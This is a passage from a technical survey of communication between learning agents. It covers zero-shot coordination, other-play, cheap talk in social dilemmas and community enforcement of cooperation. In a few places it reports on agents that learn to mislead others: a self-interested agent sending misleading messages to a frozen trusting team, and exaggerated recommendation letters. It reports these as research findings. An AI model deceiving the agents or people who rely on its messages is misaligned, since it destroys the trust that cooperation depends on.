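Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed the problem of designing agents that do well in cross-play in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In zero-shot coordination, designers may agree on a learning method in advance, but they train their agents separately and cannot agree on a code. The agents must coordinate on their first attempt, with no time to adapt. Self-driving cars from different manufacturers could face this problem. In the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins an unfamiliar team and learns about its teammates while working with them.

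### How learned messages fare with strangers

Lo and colleagues, whose contrastive method makes messages from the same stretch of an episode similar, gave every agent its own network. Agents in one team could therefore learn different codes. To check for this, the researchers fed the same observations to every agent and compared the messages $m_i$ and $m_j$ that each pair produced, using the cosine similarity

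$$\frac{m_i \cdot m_j}{\lVert m_i\rVert\,\lVert m_j\rVert}.$$

The average, called protocol symmetry, is 1 if all agents send the same message in the same situation.

| Task | DIAL | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting game | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Search for a goal | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Traffic junction | 0.69 | 0.98 |

DIAL's similarity scores are worse than they look, because each message consists of four numbers between 0 and 1 and the similarity therefore cannot be negative. If each number were either 0 or 1, two unrelated random messages would have an average similarity of about 0.5; if the numbers were spread evenly, it would be nearly 0.8. The agents in one DIAL team may therefore have had no common code. They could still work together, because each receiver takes in its teammates' messages side by side and can learn to read each sender separately. But such a team might fail if two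 members swapped places. DIAL with shared parameters largely avoids this, since all the agents send through the same network.

Agents that always sent the same message would have a symmetry score of 1, so a high score does not prove that messages are useful. However, the contrastive messages were also more informative. A classifier given these messages identified which of five regions held the goal 91% of the time, compared with 68% for DIAL's messages.

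The researchers then built teams from agents that had not trained together, some trained with the same method and others with different methods. The table includes two further methods: the autoencoder method, in which agents send a compressed version of their observation, and "positive listening", which uses a loss term from Eccles and colleagues that favours different actions after different messages. A higher reward is better in the hunting game, and fewer steps are better in the goal search.

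| Agents from separate runs | Hunting game, reward | Goal search, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | −17.2 ± 5.1 | 469 ± 15 |
| DIAL only | −22.9 ± 2.0 | 476 ± 16 |
| Autoencoder only | −37.9 ± 7.2 | 480 ± 15 |
| Positive listening only | −27.1 ± 2.9 | 492 ± 6 |
| Contrastive and DIAL | −28.8 ± 4.0 | 488 ± 17 |
| Contrastive and autoencoder | −28.5 ± 2.8 | 472 ± 14 |
| Contrastive and positive listening | −24.6 ± 5.8 | 488 ± 9 |
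| DIAL and autoencoder | −29.7 ± 3.7 | 473 ± 17 |
| DIAL and positive listening | −22.9 ± 4.0 | 486 ± 10 |
| Autoencoder and positive listening | −31.6 ± 3.8 | 440 ± 23 |

All the pairings did badly. The goal search stops after 512 steps, and most teams needed over 90% of them. In the hunting game, a capture earns 10 points, a failed attack loses 0.5 and each step loses 0.01. A team that never attacked would lose about 2 points over 200 steps, or 8 if the step penalty counted separately for each of the four agents. The mixed teams scored lower than that, probably because agents kept attacking prey that their partners had not surrounded.

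The contrastive method had the best within-method scores on both tasks, but its lead over DIAL in the goal search was only 7 steps, about half a standard deviation. Lo and colleagues did not test silent agents with partners they had not trained with, so the results do not show how much of the failure came from incompatible codes rather than incompatible ways of moving.

### Training against relabelled partners

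Hu and colleagues propose other-play, a training method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices. Their example is a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match on any of nine levers is worth 1 point, and a match on the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so their expected score with a partner trained separately the same way is only 1/9, or about 0.11. Agents trained by other-play choose the tenth lever and score 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

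Other-play randomly relabels the game for each agent in every training episode, using only symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. For agents $A$ and $B$, it maximises the average return over all these relabellings,

$$\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi} J(A, \phi(B)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, $|\Phi|$ is how many there are, and $\phi(B)$ is agent $B$ with its policy relabelled. The nine levers keep changing places, so the agents cannot agree on one of them, but the 0.9 lever always stands out.

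If all signals are interchangeable, any reshuffling of them is a symmetry, so other-play trains the receiver with every code equally often. Each signal is then equally likely to stand for any situation, and the receiver can do no better than ignore it. Other-play thus prevents misunderstandings, but it leaves the agents without a code.

Other-play helps more when messages keep some meaning after relabelling. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or rank. The colours are interchangeable, so one pair may learn that a hint about blue means "play your first card" while another uses red for this. But a hint also truthfully identifies the cards of that colour, which is useful to any partner. Self-play agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with separately trained agents. Other-play raised the second score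 to 15.32. Also training agents to predict whether their cards were playable raised it to 22.07 with other-play and 17.65 without. In games with 20 people from a board game club, the best other-play agent averaged 15.75 and a self-play agent averaged 9.15.

Other-play requires the designer to list the symmetries, whereas in *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) agents discover them. Each designer trains several policies and searches for relabellings that turn one good policy into another that scores about as well in self-play. These relabellings need not be exact symmetries of the rules, so they cover more of the conventions a separately trained partner might have learned. In Hanabi, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 4.02 with separately trained partners. Other-play raised the score to 8.61 with all 120 colour relabellings and to 21.64 with 11 learned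 relabellings.

The results were weaker in the cooking game Overcooked V2. Learned symmetries raised the cross-play score from 6.7 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because agents did worse with their own partners.

These tests mostly pair agents from the same program that differ only in their random seeds, whereas real strangers would come from different programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues checked whether this matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026). They wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network type, starting weights and learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded 11 versions with poor self-play scores. Agents from the remaining 11 averaged 4.89 with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from different versions, a difference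 well within the uncertainty.

Pairing agents trained from different random seeds therefore seems a reasonable test for other-play. But the study covers only one game and one underlying learning algorithm, and both sides used other-play in every pairing. It does not show how an agent would perform with a partner trained with a different method, as in Lo and colleagues' mixed teams.

### Signals with unequal costs

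Other-play has no way to distinguish signals that cost nothing, but differences in cost can provide one that all agents can discover. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), a sender sees one of five goals and sends one of 17 signals, and the receiver has to name the goal. One signal has the lowest cost, and the other 16 form four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. Some goals are more common than others. The best code gives the most common goal the lowest-cost signal, the next most common goal a signal from the group with the next lowest cost, and so on.

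Self-play agents scored 0.95 with their training partners but 0.24 with agents trained separately, because each pair had picked different signals within the groups of signals with equal costs. A receiver that always named the most common goal would have scored 0.44. Other-play, given these groups, scored 0.93 with both kinds of partner. The researchers' own method, which finds the groups by comparing trained policies, did equally well.

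The method needs both unequal costs and unequal frequencies, as its scores with strangers show.

| | Goals equally common | Some goals more common |
|---|---|---|
| Free signals | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Signals with unequal costs | 0.20 | 0.93 |

If all five goals are equally common, agents trained separately have no shared reason to match any particular goal with the signal that takes the least effort, so their score is 1/5, as expected by chance.

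Even where a unique best code exists, training may not find it. In a simpler version with ten signals, all with different costs, self-play agents scored only 0.42 when paired with agents trained separately. Keeping only the best-trained pairs raised the score to 0.96. Finding the best code is difficult partly because agents have little incentive to order the rare goals correctly. The five goals have probabilities of about 0.44, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09. If their signals cost 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, swapping the signals for the two most common goals raises the average cost by 0.22 units, but swapping those for the two rarest raises it by only 0.02.

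### Varied training partners

Another approach is to train an agent with many partners, in the hope that it will also understand new ones. Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, using simulated robot arms that signal by moving. They taught an observer to interpret several independently trained senders, then tested it on senders it had never seen.

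With ten possible meanings, the observer correctly interpreted 30% of the new senders' movements, slightly less than the 34% it would have scored by always choosing the most common meaning. Its accuracy rose to 61% when it received the energy used by each movement instead of the movement itself. It reached 56% from the movements alone if the senders had first practised moving with little energy. Variety among the senders helped when they shared a tendency the observer could detect, in this case using less energy for common meanings.

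Without such a common feature, variety leads to the same problem as other-play. A receiver that has trained with all $n!$ codes equally often, and cannot find out which one its partner uses, learns that the signals carry no information. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents for Hanabi, but this did not produce high cross-play scores.

### Sharing attention in place of messages

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) replaces learned messages with information about where each agent is looking. Each agent's network produces an attention map of how much weight it gives each part of the scene, and its partner receives this map one step later. An extra training term encourages agents to focus on objects that their partner is about to focus on. The agents also train with other-play.

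The simplest test is a game in which two agents have seven steps to look at five cards. Each agent then privately picks a card, and they score 1 if they picked the same one.

| Training | With training partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | perfect | chance |
| Other-play | chance | chance |
| Shared attention | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Agents trained by self-play agree on a card during training, but that agreement doesn't help them with a partner trained separately. Other-play prevents such agreements, but leaves the agents with no way to choose a card. With shared attention, they can settle on one during the game, because attention weight on the third card refers to that card in every training run.

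The attention map is still a message, so it needs a channel. The scene fixes its meaning, but only for agents that produce and read such maps. The designer must also know the game's symmetries and supply a program that identifies the relevant objects during training. Without other-play, the shared map or the object-based training term, the score with separately trained partners fell to chance.

In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, shared attention scored 0.446 with separately trained partners, compared with 0.229 for self-play. Its advantage was smaller in Overcooked V2, where it scored 132 points, compared with 117 for other-play and 125 for the best competing method, whose score was uncertain by about 14 points. The agents' views overlapped for only about two thirds of each episode, which limited what they could learn from each other's attention.

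### A language fixed in advance

Designers can also choose one language for all the agents before training. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) taught agents a small vocabulary for describing what they see, with phrases such as "Prey North". A hand-written program supplied correct descriptions during training. Each agent had its own network and learned to produce and understand these descriptions while learning to hunt.

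The researchers then formed teams of four whose members came from anywhere between one and four separate training runs. Teams with self-invented messages became clearly less successful as the number of runs increased. Teams that had learned the language declined only moderately and remained the best regardless of the number of runs. Silent teams hardly changed, which suggests that most of the losses in the other teams came from misread messages. But agents that communicate may also develop more specialised ways of moving, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

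In one comparison, agents that sent vectors trained to resemble a language model's representation of the correct description still lost about as much from being mixed with separately trained agents as those with wholly invented codes. The agents that sent actual words could also respond to a person. When the researchers inserted a message about prey to the north, these agents became more likely to go north, although the effect was less clear for some other directions.

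Agents that share a vocabulary may still act differently on the same information. Two agents that both understand "Prey North" still need to decide who approaches from which side. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from large language models, which already share English. Teams of models had to survive in a simulated world where some tasks required several agents to act together. Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. Teams that mixed different models earned less from the joint tasks than teams of identical models, but made more progress on the rest of the game.

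This fits the idea that agents can share a language without sharing conventions, but the mixed-team experiments were preliminary, and models also differ in how well they coordinate with copies of themselves. In the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available coordination reward and GPT-5.4 earned 4.2%, though both models have since been superseded.

### What repeated meetings add

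A receiver that meets the same stranger repeatedly can learn its code. Suppose there are $n$ equally likely situations, the sender's code never changes, and the receiver finds out the right answer after every round. Once it has seen a signal, it knows what that signal means. For an unfamiliar signal, it guesses among the situations it has not yet matched. Its expected score in round $t$ is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{t-1} + \frac{u_t}{n},$$

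where $u_t$ is the probability that at least one signal is still unfamiliar.

| Situations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

If a stranger replaces the sender after every round, the score stays at $1/n$. The receiver also has to recognise when the sender is the same, or it may apply one partner's code to another.

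The structure of the code affects how quickly a partner can learn it. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) found that people learned agents' signals faster and better when the signals were based on learned prototypes than when they were arbitrary, separate symbols.

Only one agent should adapt at a time. If two agents have opposite codes for "clear" and "blocked" and both switch after a failure, their codes are still opposite. Muglich and colleagues analyse a similar problem in a game where two strangers each pull one of three levers, see each other's choice and then play once more. They match in the first round a third of the time and can then repeat their choice. If they don't match, exactly one lever is unused, and both can switch to it. This gives an expected 4/3 matches over two rounds, compared with 2/3 if they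 guessed both times. The method fails with only two levers. After a match, both agents could stay or both could switch, and agents trained separately may have learned different rules.

The extra rounds can take place within a single encounter, as in the card game, where the agents used seven steps to agree on a card. But an agent can use this time only if its policy can adapt. CommNet, DIAL and TarMAC keep their weights fixed after training, so a receiver would have to store an unfamiliar agent's code in its recurrent memory. Training with only one code does not reward a network for learning to do this.

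## Messages between agents with different interests

Agents with separate rewards can fail to help each other even when they share a code and a perfect channel, because the sender may gain by misleading the receiver. Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them does not directly change anyone's payoff and commits nobody to anything. How much cheap talk can achieve depends on the game.

### A promise in the prisoner's dilemma

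In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, use these payoffs for each agent:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the agents play once, after exchanging any messages they like. Let $q$ be the probability an agent gives, after reading the messages, to its partner cooperating. Its expected payoffs are

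$$U_C = 3q, \qquad U_D = 5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q, \qquad U_D - U_C = 1 + q.$$

Defecting is better by at least 1 for every value of $q$. Messages can change only $q$, not the payoffs, so no message makes cooperation the better action. The partner faces the same choice, so both defect and earn 1 each instead of 3.

A convincing promise to cooperate even makes defecting more tempting to the agent that receives it, since the advantage of defecting grows from 1 to 2 points as $q$ goes from 0 to 1. The promise also doesn't reveal what the sender plans to do, because the partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to a sender that plans to cooperate and 4 to one that plans to defect, so both would make the promise.

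The proof covers a single encounter between agents that maximise their own payoffs. Repetition can change the result. In a repeated game in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), language-model agents used messages to return to cooperation after both had defected. Lorè and colleagues also found that one-sentence messages raised cooperation among small language models by at least 18 percentage points in each of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. But their agents played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end, and they were poor at maximising their payoffs. In a game where one action is always better, two agents running Qwen 2.5 both switched actions every round in 591 of 600 matches without messages.

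### A promise in the stag hunt

A stag hunt uses the same four numbers in a different arrangement. Two hunters get 5 each if they both hunt the stag and 1 each if they both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 3. If $q$ is the probability that the partner hunts the stag, the expected reward is $5q$ for hunting the stag and $1+2q$ for hunting rabbits, so the stag is better whenever $q$ is above 1/3. A message that raises $q$ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore changes the best action from hunting rabbits to hunting the stag.

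In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four different language models played a stag hunt. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each model could first send one word.

Robert Aumann objected in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a hunter wants its partner to go for the stag whatever it intends to do itself. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate his point with a riskier stag:

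| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 9 | 0 |
| Agent hunts rabbits | 8 | 7 |

Hunting the stag is now better only if $q$ is above 7/8. A hunter that plans to hunt rabbits earns 8 if its partner hunts the stag and 7 otherwise, so it too would announce "stag". *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

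Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a speaker who is believed gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting hare. It is not self-signalling, because a speaker who plans to hunt hare also wants to be believed. "I will cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma is neither.

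As Lo (2007) explains in *Language and Coordination Games*, Farrell held that a listener should believe any self-committing statement, while Aumann required it to be self-signalling as well. Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on hunting stag. The disagreement seems to be partly about when the speaker decides what to hunt. If a hunter speaks before deciding and expects its partner to believe it, its best choice is to keep its word. A hunter that has already decided to hunt rabbits, perhaps because it doubts its partner, sends the same message but hunts rabbits anyway.

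Experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) give some support to both views. Talk moved players towards the better outcome, but its effect depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred that their opponent make a particular choice. If a lone rabbit hunter earned 7 instead of 8 in the table above, it would not care what its partner did and would have no reason to lie.

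The effect of messages depended on the payoffs for language models too. Madmoun and Lahlou ran a game in which four agents could contribute to a common pot, which was then multiplied by a fixed amount, and could pay to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. They say this happened because agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100% and the average payoff from 457.9 to 480.0. If the agents split the pot equally, each token returns 0.4 to its contributor in the first game and 1 in the second. The second game is therefore not a dilemma, because contributors get back everything they put in.

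### Senders trained to help

Learned messages more often describe what the sender has observed than what it plans to do. CommNet and DIAL train the sender to make those descriptions useful to the receiver, which makes sense only when the two agents have the same interests.

A rival on CommNet's channel would receive the hidden states that the other agents use to choose their actions, and so would learn about their plans. In DIAL, a sender with its own reward would still learn to improve its rivals' predictions, because training adjusts its messages to reduce the receivers' errors.

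*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this an altruistic design and tests it on a game about recommendation letters. A third of a professor's students are strong. The professor knows which ones, and earns 1 point for each student a company hires. The company earns 1 point for each strong student it hires and loses 1 for each weak one. The table shows calculated average rewards per student.

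| Letters | Professor | Company | Methods that led there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative, so the company hires nobody | 0 | 0 | Ordinary policy gradient |
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/3 | DIAL |
| Recommend every strong student and half the weak ones | 2/3 | 0 | Policy gradients with a constraint |

With the last kind of letter, half the recommended students are strong, so the company just breaks even by hiring them. The constraint requires the professor to write letters that are worth following. DIAL gave the company its best outcome, but the professor got only half of what it could have earned by exaggerating. Ordinary policy gradient let the professor pursue its own reward, but the company learned to ignore the letters, which hurt both of them.

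A self-interested agent can also learn to deceive agents that trust its messages. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers trained a cooperative team, froze its policies and then trained one self-interested agent on the same channel. That agent learned to send misleading messages. Because the frozen team could not learn to distrust it, the experiment shows how vulnerable a trusting team is, but not what would happen if the team could also adapt.

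### IC3Net: learning when to stay silent

Singh and colleagues designed IC3Net for agents whose interests may conflict. It keeps CommNet's averaging but trains each agent on its own reward and adds a gate, a small network that outputs 1 to send and 0 to stay silent:

$$g_j^{t+1} = f^g(h_j^t), \qquad c_j^{t+1} = \frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{k\neq j} g_k^{t+1} h_k^{t+1}.$$

If two other agents have states of 4 and 6 and the second closes its gate, the average drops from 5 to 2, because a silent agent still counts, as zero. The gate is trained by policy gradient, like the choice of actions.

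Each agent in IC3Net has one gate for all its listeners, so it cannot inform a teammate without also informing a rival. When the gate is open, the agent sends its hidden state. As Singh and colleagues describe the training, the network that controls one agent includes the parts that produce the other agents' messages, so a receiver's reward helps shape the messages it receives. A sender can therefore withhold help, but it has little means of learning to mislead.

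In the main test, predators search for a stationary prey. A predator loses 0.05 points per step until it finds the prey, then earns a reward that depends on the setting and on the number of predators already there.

| Setting | Reward per step, alone on the prey | With ten predators on the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Singh and colleagues studied the gate on a 5 × 5 grid where the prey could also send messages. The prey earned 0.05 per step until a predator found it, so revealing its position lowered its reward, and it learned to stay silent in every setting. The predators sent messages almost constantly in the cooperative setting but rarely in the competitive one, where they sent them mostly before reaching the prey. The prey took longest to stop sending messages in the cooperative setting, probably because it shared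 its weights with predators that were learning to send them.

### What TarMAC leaks to rivals

TarMAC's broadcasts also reach rivals. Softmax never gives a message a weight of exactly zero, and *TarMAC* states that there is "always 'leakage' of the agent's state" to other agents. The leak can be large, because a rival that benefits from a message can learn a query that gives that message most of the weight.

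Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues used a version of DIAL with continuous messages to measure how much harm eavesdropping can do (*Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Two predators chase two prey, and each predator's target is known only to its teammate. The table gives the predators' reward over five training runs.

| Predators' messages | Average over training | Average of each run's best |
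|---|---|---|
| None | −119.8 | −43.6 |
| Private | −64.5 | −17.6 |
| Overheard by the prey | −129.2 | −24.0 |

Averaged over training, predators whose messages the prey could hear did no better than silent predators, though the results varied widely. At their best, they did much better than silent ones. The predators had learned a working code in both cases, so the researchers attribute the loss to the prey's use of that code.

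TarMAC avoids the leak by adding IC3Net's gate. Each agent first chooses whether to send a message, and attention then weights only the messages sent.

### Ten predators and one prey

The combined method was tested in the mixed setting on a 20 × 20 grid. Ten predators, each seeing only the cells around it, had up to 80 steps to reach the prey, and fewer steps meant a better result.

| Method | Average steps |
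|---|---|
| No messages, individual rewards | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| CommNet | 76.5 ± 1.3 |
| IC3Net | 52.4 ± 3.4 |
| IC3Net with the gate always open | 50.2 ± 3.4 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC's attention | 41.7 ± 5.8 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC's attention, two rounds | 35.6 ± 4.0 |

IC3Net's lead over CommNet came from combining individual rewards with messages. Individual rewards without messages did not help much. The option to stay silent does not explain the lead, because the predators did at least as well with their gates fixed open. Adding attention and a second round of communication saved another 17 steps, though the results with attention come from only three runs.

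Kaman could not reproduce the IC3Net figure. His five runs averaged about 75 steps, and CommNet used all 80 without success. He suspects the original study involved unreported tuning, so the size of IC3Net's advantage is uncertain.

Cooperation is also much easier in this task than in a prisoner's dilemma. The prey benefits from staying hidden, but the predators mostly share a goal. In the mixed setting, a predator that is still searching loses nothing by telling the others what it has seen, and it benefits from their reports. Their interests conflict slightly once a predator reaches the prey, because it stops earning reward when the last predator joins it. A predator that arrives at step 20 earns 1.5 points if the search ends at step 50 and 3 if it lasts all 80 steps. Even so, no predator faces a choice in which helping lowers its reward regardless of what the others do.

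### Cheap talk among neighbours

Cheap talk can support cooperation in a social dilemma if agents interact repeatedly with the same neighbours. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, modelled a population whose members may signal an intention to cooperate before each game. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1+r$ and the cooperator gets $-r$. Defecting therefore gains a player $r$ whatever the other player does.

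The model has four strategies. Unconditional cooperators signal and cooperate. Conditional cooperators signal, but cooperate only if the other player signals too. Silent defectors neither signal nor cooperate, and false signallers signal and then defect. Conditional cooperators and false signallers pay a reasoning cost $\gamma$ in every game. With $r = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the rules give these payoffs to the strategy in each row:

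| | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Silent defector | False signaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Conditional cooperator | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Silent defector | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False signaller | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Players tend to copy others who earn more. When any player could meet any other, cooperation lasted only if payoffs had little influence on copying. When payoffs had more influence, false signallers took over if reasoning carried no payoff penalty, and silent defectors took over if the penalty was 0.1.

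Song and colleagues then placed 40,000 players on a square grid, where each played with and copied only its four neighbours, so cooperators could form clusters. A silent defector surrounded by unconditional cooperators earns 4.8, and each of those neighbours earns 2.8 if its other three neighbours also cooperate. If the defector's neighbours are conditional cooperators instead, it earns nothing and they each earn 2.6, so it tends to copy them. Unconditional cooperators can then replace conditional ones because they lose no payoff to reasoning, and silent defectors can invade the unconditional cooperators in turn, creating a cycle that maintains some cooperation.

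The outcome depends on the penalty for reasoning. At $r = 0.2$, false signallers dominated when there was no penalty. With a small penalty, conditional cooperators survived alongside both kinds of defector. A penalty between about 0.16 and 0.26 eliminated false signallers, and both kinds of cooperator survived alongside silent defectors. Above about 0.27, the penalty was too high for conditional cooperation, and silent defectors won. At $r = 0.02$, the dilemma was weak enough for clusters to sustain cooperation without useful signals.

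The players need no names or memories of one another, but they need to stay beside the same neighbours. The simulations used only a regular grid, error-free signals and a strong tendency to copy higher earners, and they left out four of the eight possible strategies. The players copied ready-made strategies, so the model does not show that agents trained by policy gradient would discover conditional cooperation.

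## Anonymous encounters that do not repeat

No message makes cooperation the better choice in a single prisoner's dilemma between self-interested agents. Repetition can, because an agent that defects now may earn less reward later. This requires its later partners to know what it did, which is simplest when they are the same partners and can recognise it.

### What repetition and recognition supply

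Take the payoffs used earlier: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. After every round, the game continues with probability $\delta$. Both agents use permanent retaliation, which means that they cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. An agent that always cooperates expects $3/(1-\delta)$ in total. One that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation pays at least as well if

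$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

At a continuation probability of 0.75, cooperating earns 12 and defecting earns 8, but at 0.25 cooperating earns only 4 and defecting earns 5.33. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not certain, since two agents that always defect also have no reason to change. *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* reports an experiment in which people played games that continued or ended at random. They cooperated 9% of the time in one-shot games and 38% of the time when the continuation probability was 0.75.

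Suppose each agent gets a new partner every round and cannot tell partners apart. A defector gains 2 points, and its next partner does not know that it defected. If the victim retaliated, it would only punish whoever it met next. Defecting is therefore better in every round, however long the game lasts.

Recognition helps if the same partners come round again often enough. Let $N$ agents pair up at random every round, and let each retaliate only against agents that have defected against it. A defection gains 2 points now and costs 2 points at every later meeting with that partner, so the agent must expect at least one more meeting:

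$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{N-1} \;\ge\; 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

In a population of 500, this means a continuation probability of 0.998, or a game that lasts 500 rounds on average.

### Defection that spreads

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) show that a population can sustain cooperation even if its members never recognise one another. Each player cooperates until anyone defects against it, then defects against everyone.

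Suppose A defects against B in a population of four. With probability 1/3, A and B meet again in the next round, and the defection doesn't spread yet. Otherwise, each defects against one of the other two players, and from then on all four defect. Players that A never cheated punish it without knowing that it started the defection.

The table gives the lowest continuation probability that deters a first defection for the payoffs above. The two lowest figures in the last column are approximate.

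| Players | Recognise partners and retaliate individually | Anonymous, with spreading defection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.965 |

Spreading defection requires less patience because the number of defectors nearly doubles each round at first. Defectors outnumber cooperators after about 9 rounds among 500 players and about 20 rounds among a million. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, calls the resulting condition "quite permissive", since the time defection takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of the population.

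The threat must also be credible. A patient player who sees a defection may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse. In one of Ellison's solutions, a public random signal occasionally restarts cooperation, which weakens the punishment until it is only just enough to deter a player from defecting first. Once others are defecting, a player does better by joining them.

### Why it breaks down in large populations

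With the basic strategy, a single mistake starts a collapse of cooperation. If each of 500 players defects by accident once in 1,000 rounds, a mistake happens every two rounds on average. Ellison's restarts limit the damage, and he proved that with them cooperation survives small amounts of noise. But Wolitzky points out that this result holds for a population of fixed size as mistakes become rarer. It does not cover a growing population in which the expected number of mistakes per round stays the same.

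Players who always defect are a bigger problem. Wolitzky reports a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya for populations in which each player has a small, independent chance of being such a defector. As the population grows, the average payoff in every equilibrium falls towards that of mutual defection, however patient the players are.

One more defector barely changes what anyone sees. If each of 500 players has a 1% chance of being a permanent defector, the probability of exactly five is 18% and of exactly six is 15%. A rational player who decides to defect forever makes a population with five permanent defectors look like one with six. The others cannot respond very differently to the two cases, so the new defector keeps its gains and loses little. The same is true of every other rational player.

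Recognising partners is not enough to sustain cooperation if each pair meets too rarely. A player learns about only one other player per round, so checking on $N$ players takes a number of rounds proportional to $N$, and punishment then comes too late to deter defection. Wolitzky reports that cooperation becomes possible again, under mild conditions, if partners first tell each other what they think of everyone else, because the information passed on at each meeting then grows with the population. Cheap talk can therefore support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma when it conveys past behaviour, but this kind of gossip only works if the players have names.

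### When the warning arrives late

Agents with a communication network can send warnings directly, but the warnings take time to arrive. In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) analyse two players who each have an agent at every one of $n$ locations. Their example is two security companies with software on the same servers, where each program can share data about threats or withhold it. The two agents at each location play one prisoner's dilemma, and the locations take their turns in random order. An agent that sees a defection sends an alarm through the network, and any agent that has received the alarm defects when it plays.

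If an alarm needs at most $\tau$ rounds to reach every location, the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 turn their condition for full cooperation into

$$\frac{(n-\tau)(n-\tau-1)}{(2n-\tau)(\tau+1)} \;\ge\; 1.$$

With no delay, three locations are enough to meet the condition. With 20 locations, the condition allows a delay of up to 5 rounds, and with 100 locations, up to 28. In very large networks, the limit is about 29% of the number of locations. If alarms take $n-1$ rounds or more, the condition fails for any prisoner's dilemma, because a defector can finish most of the game before the news spreads.

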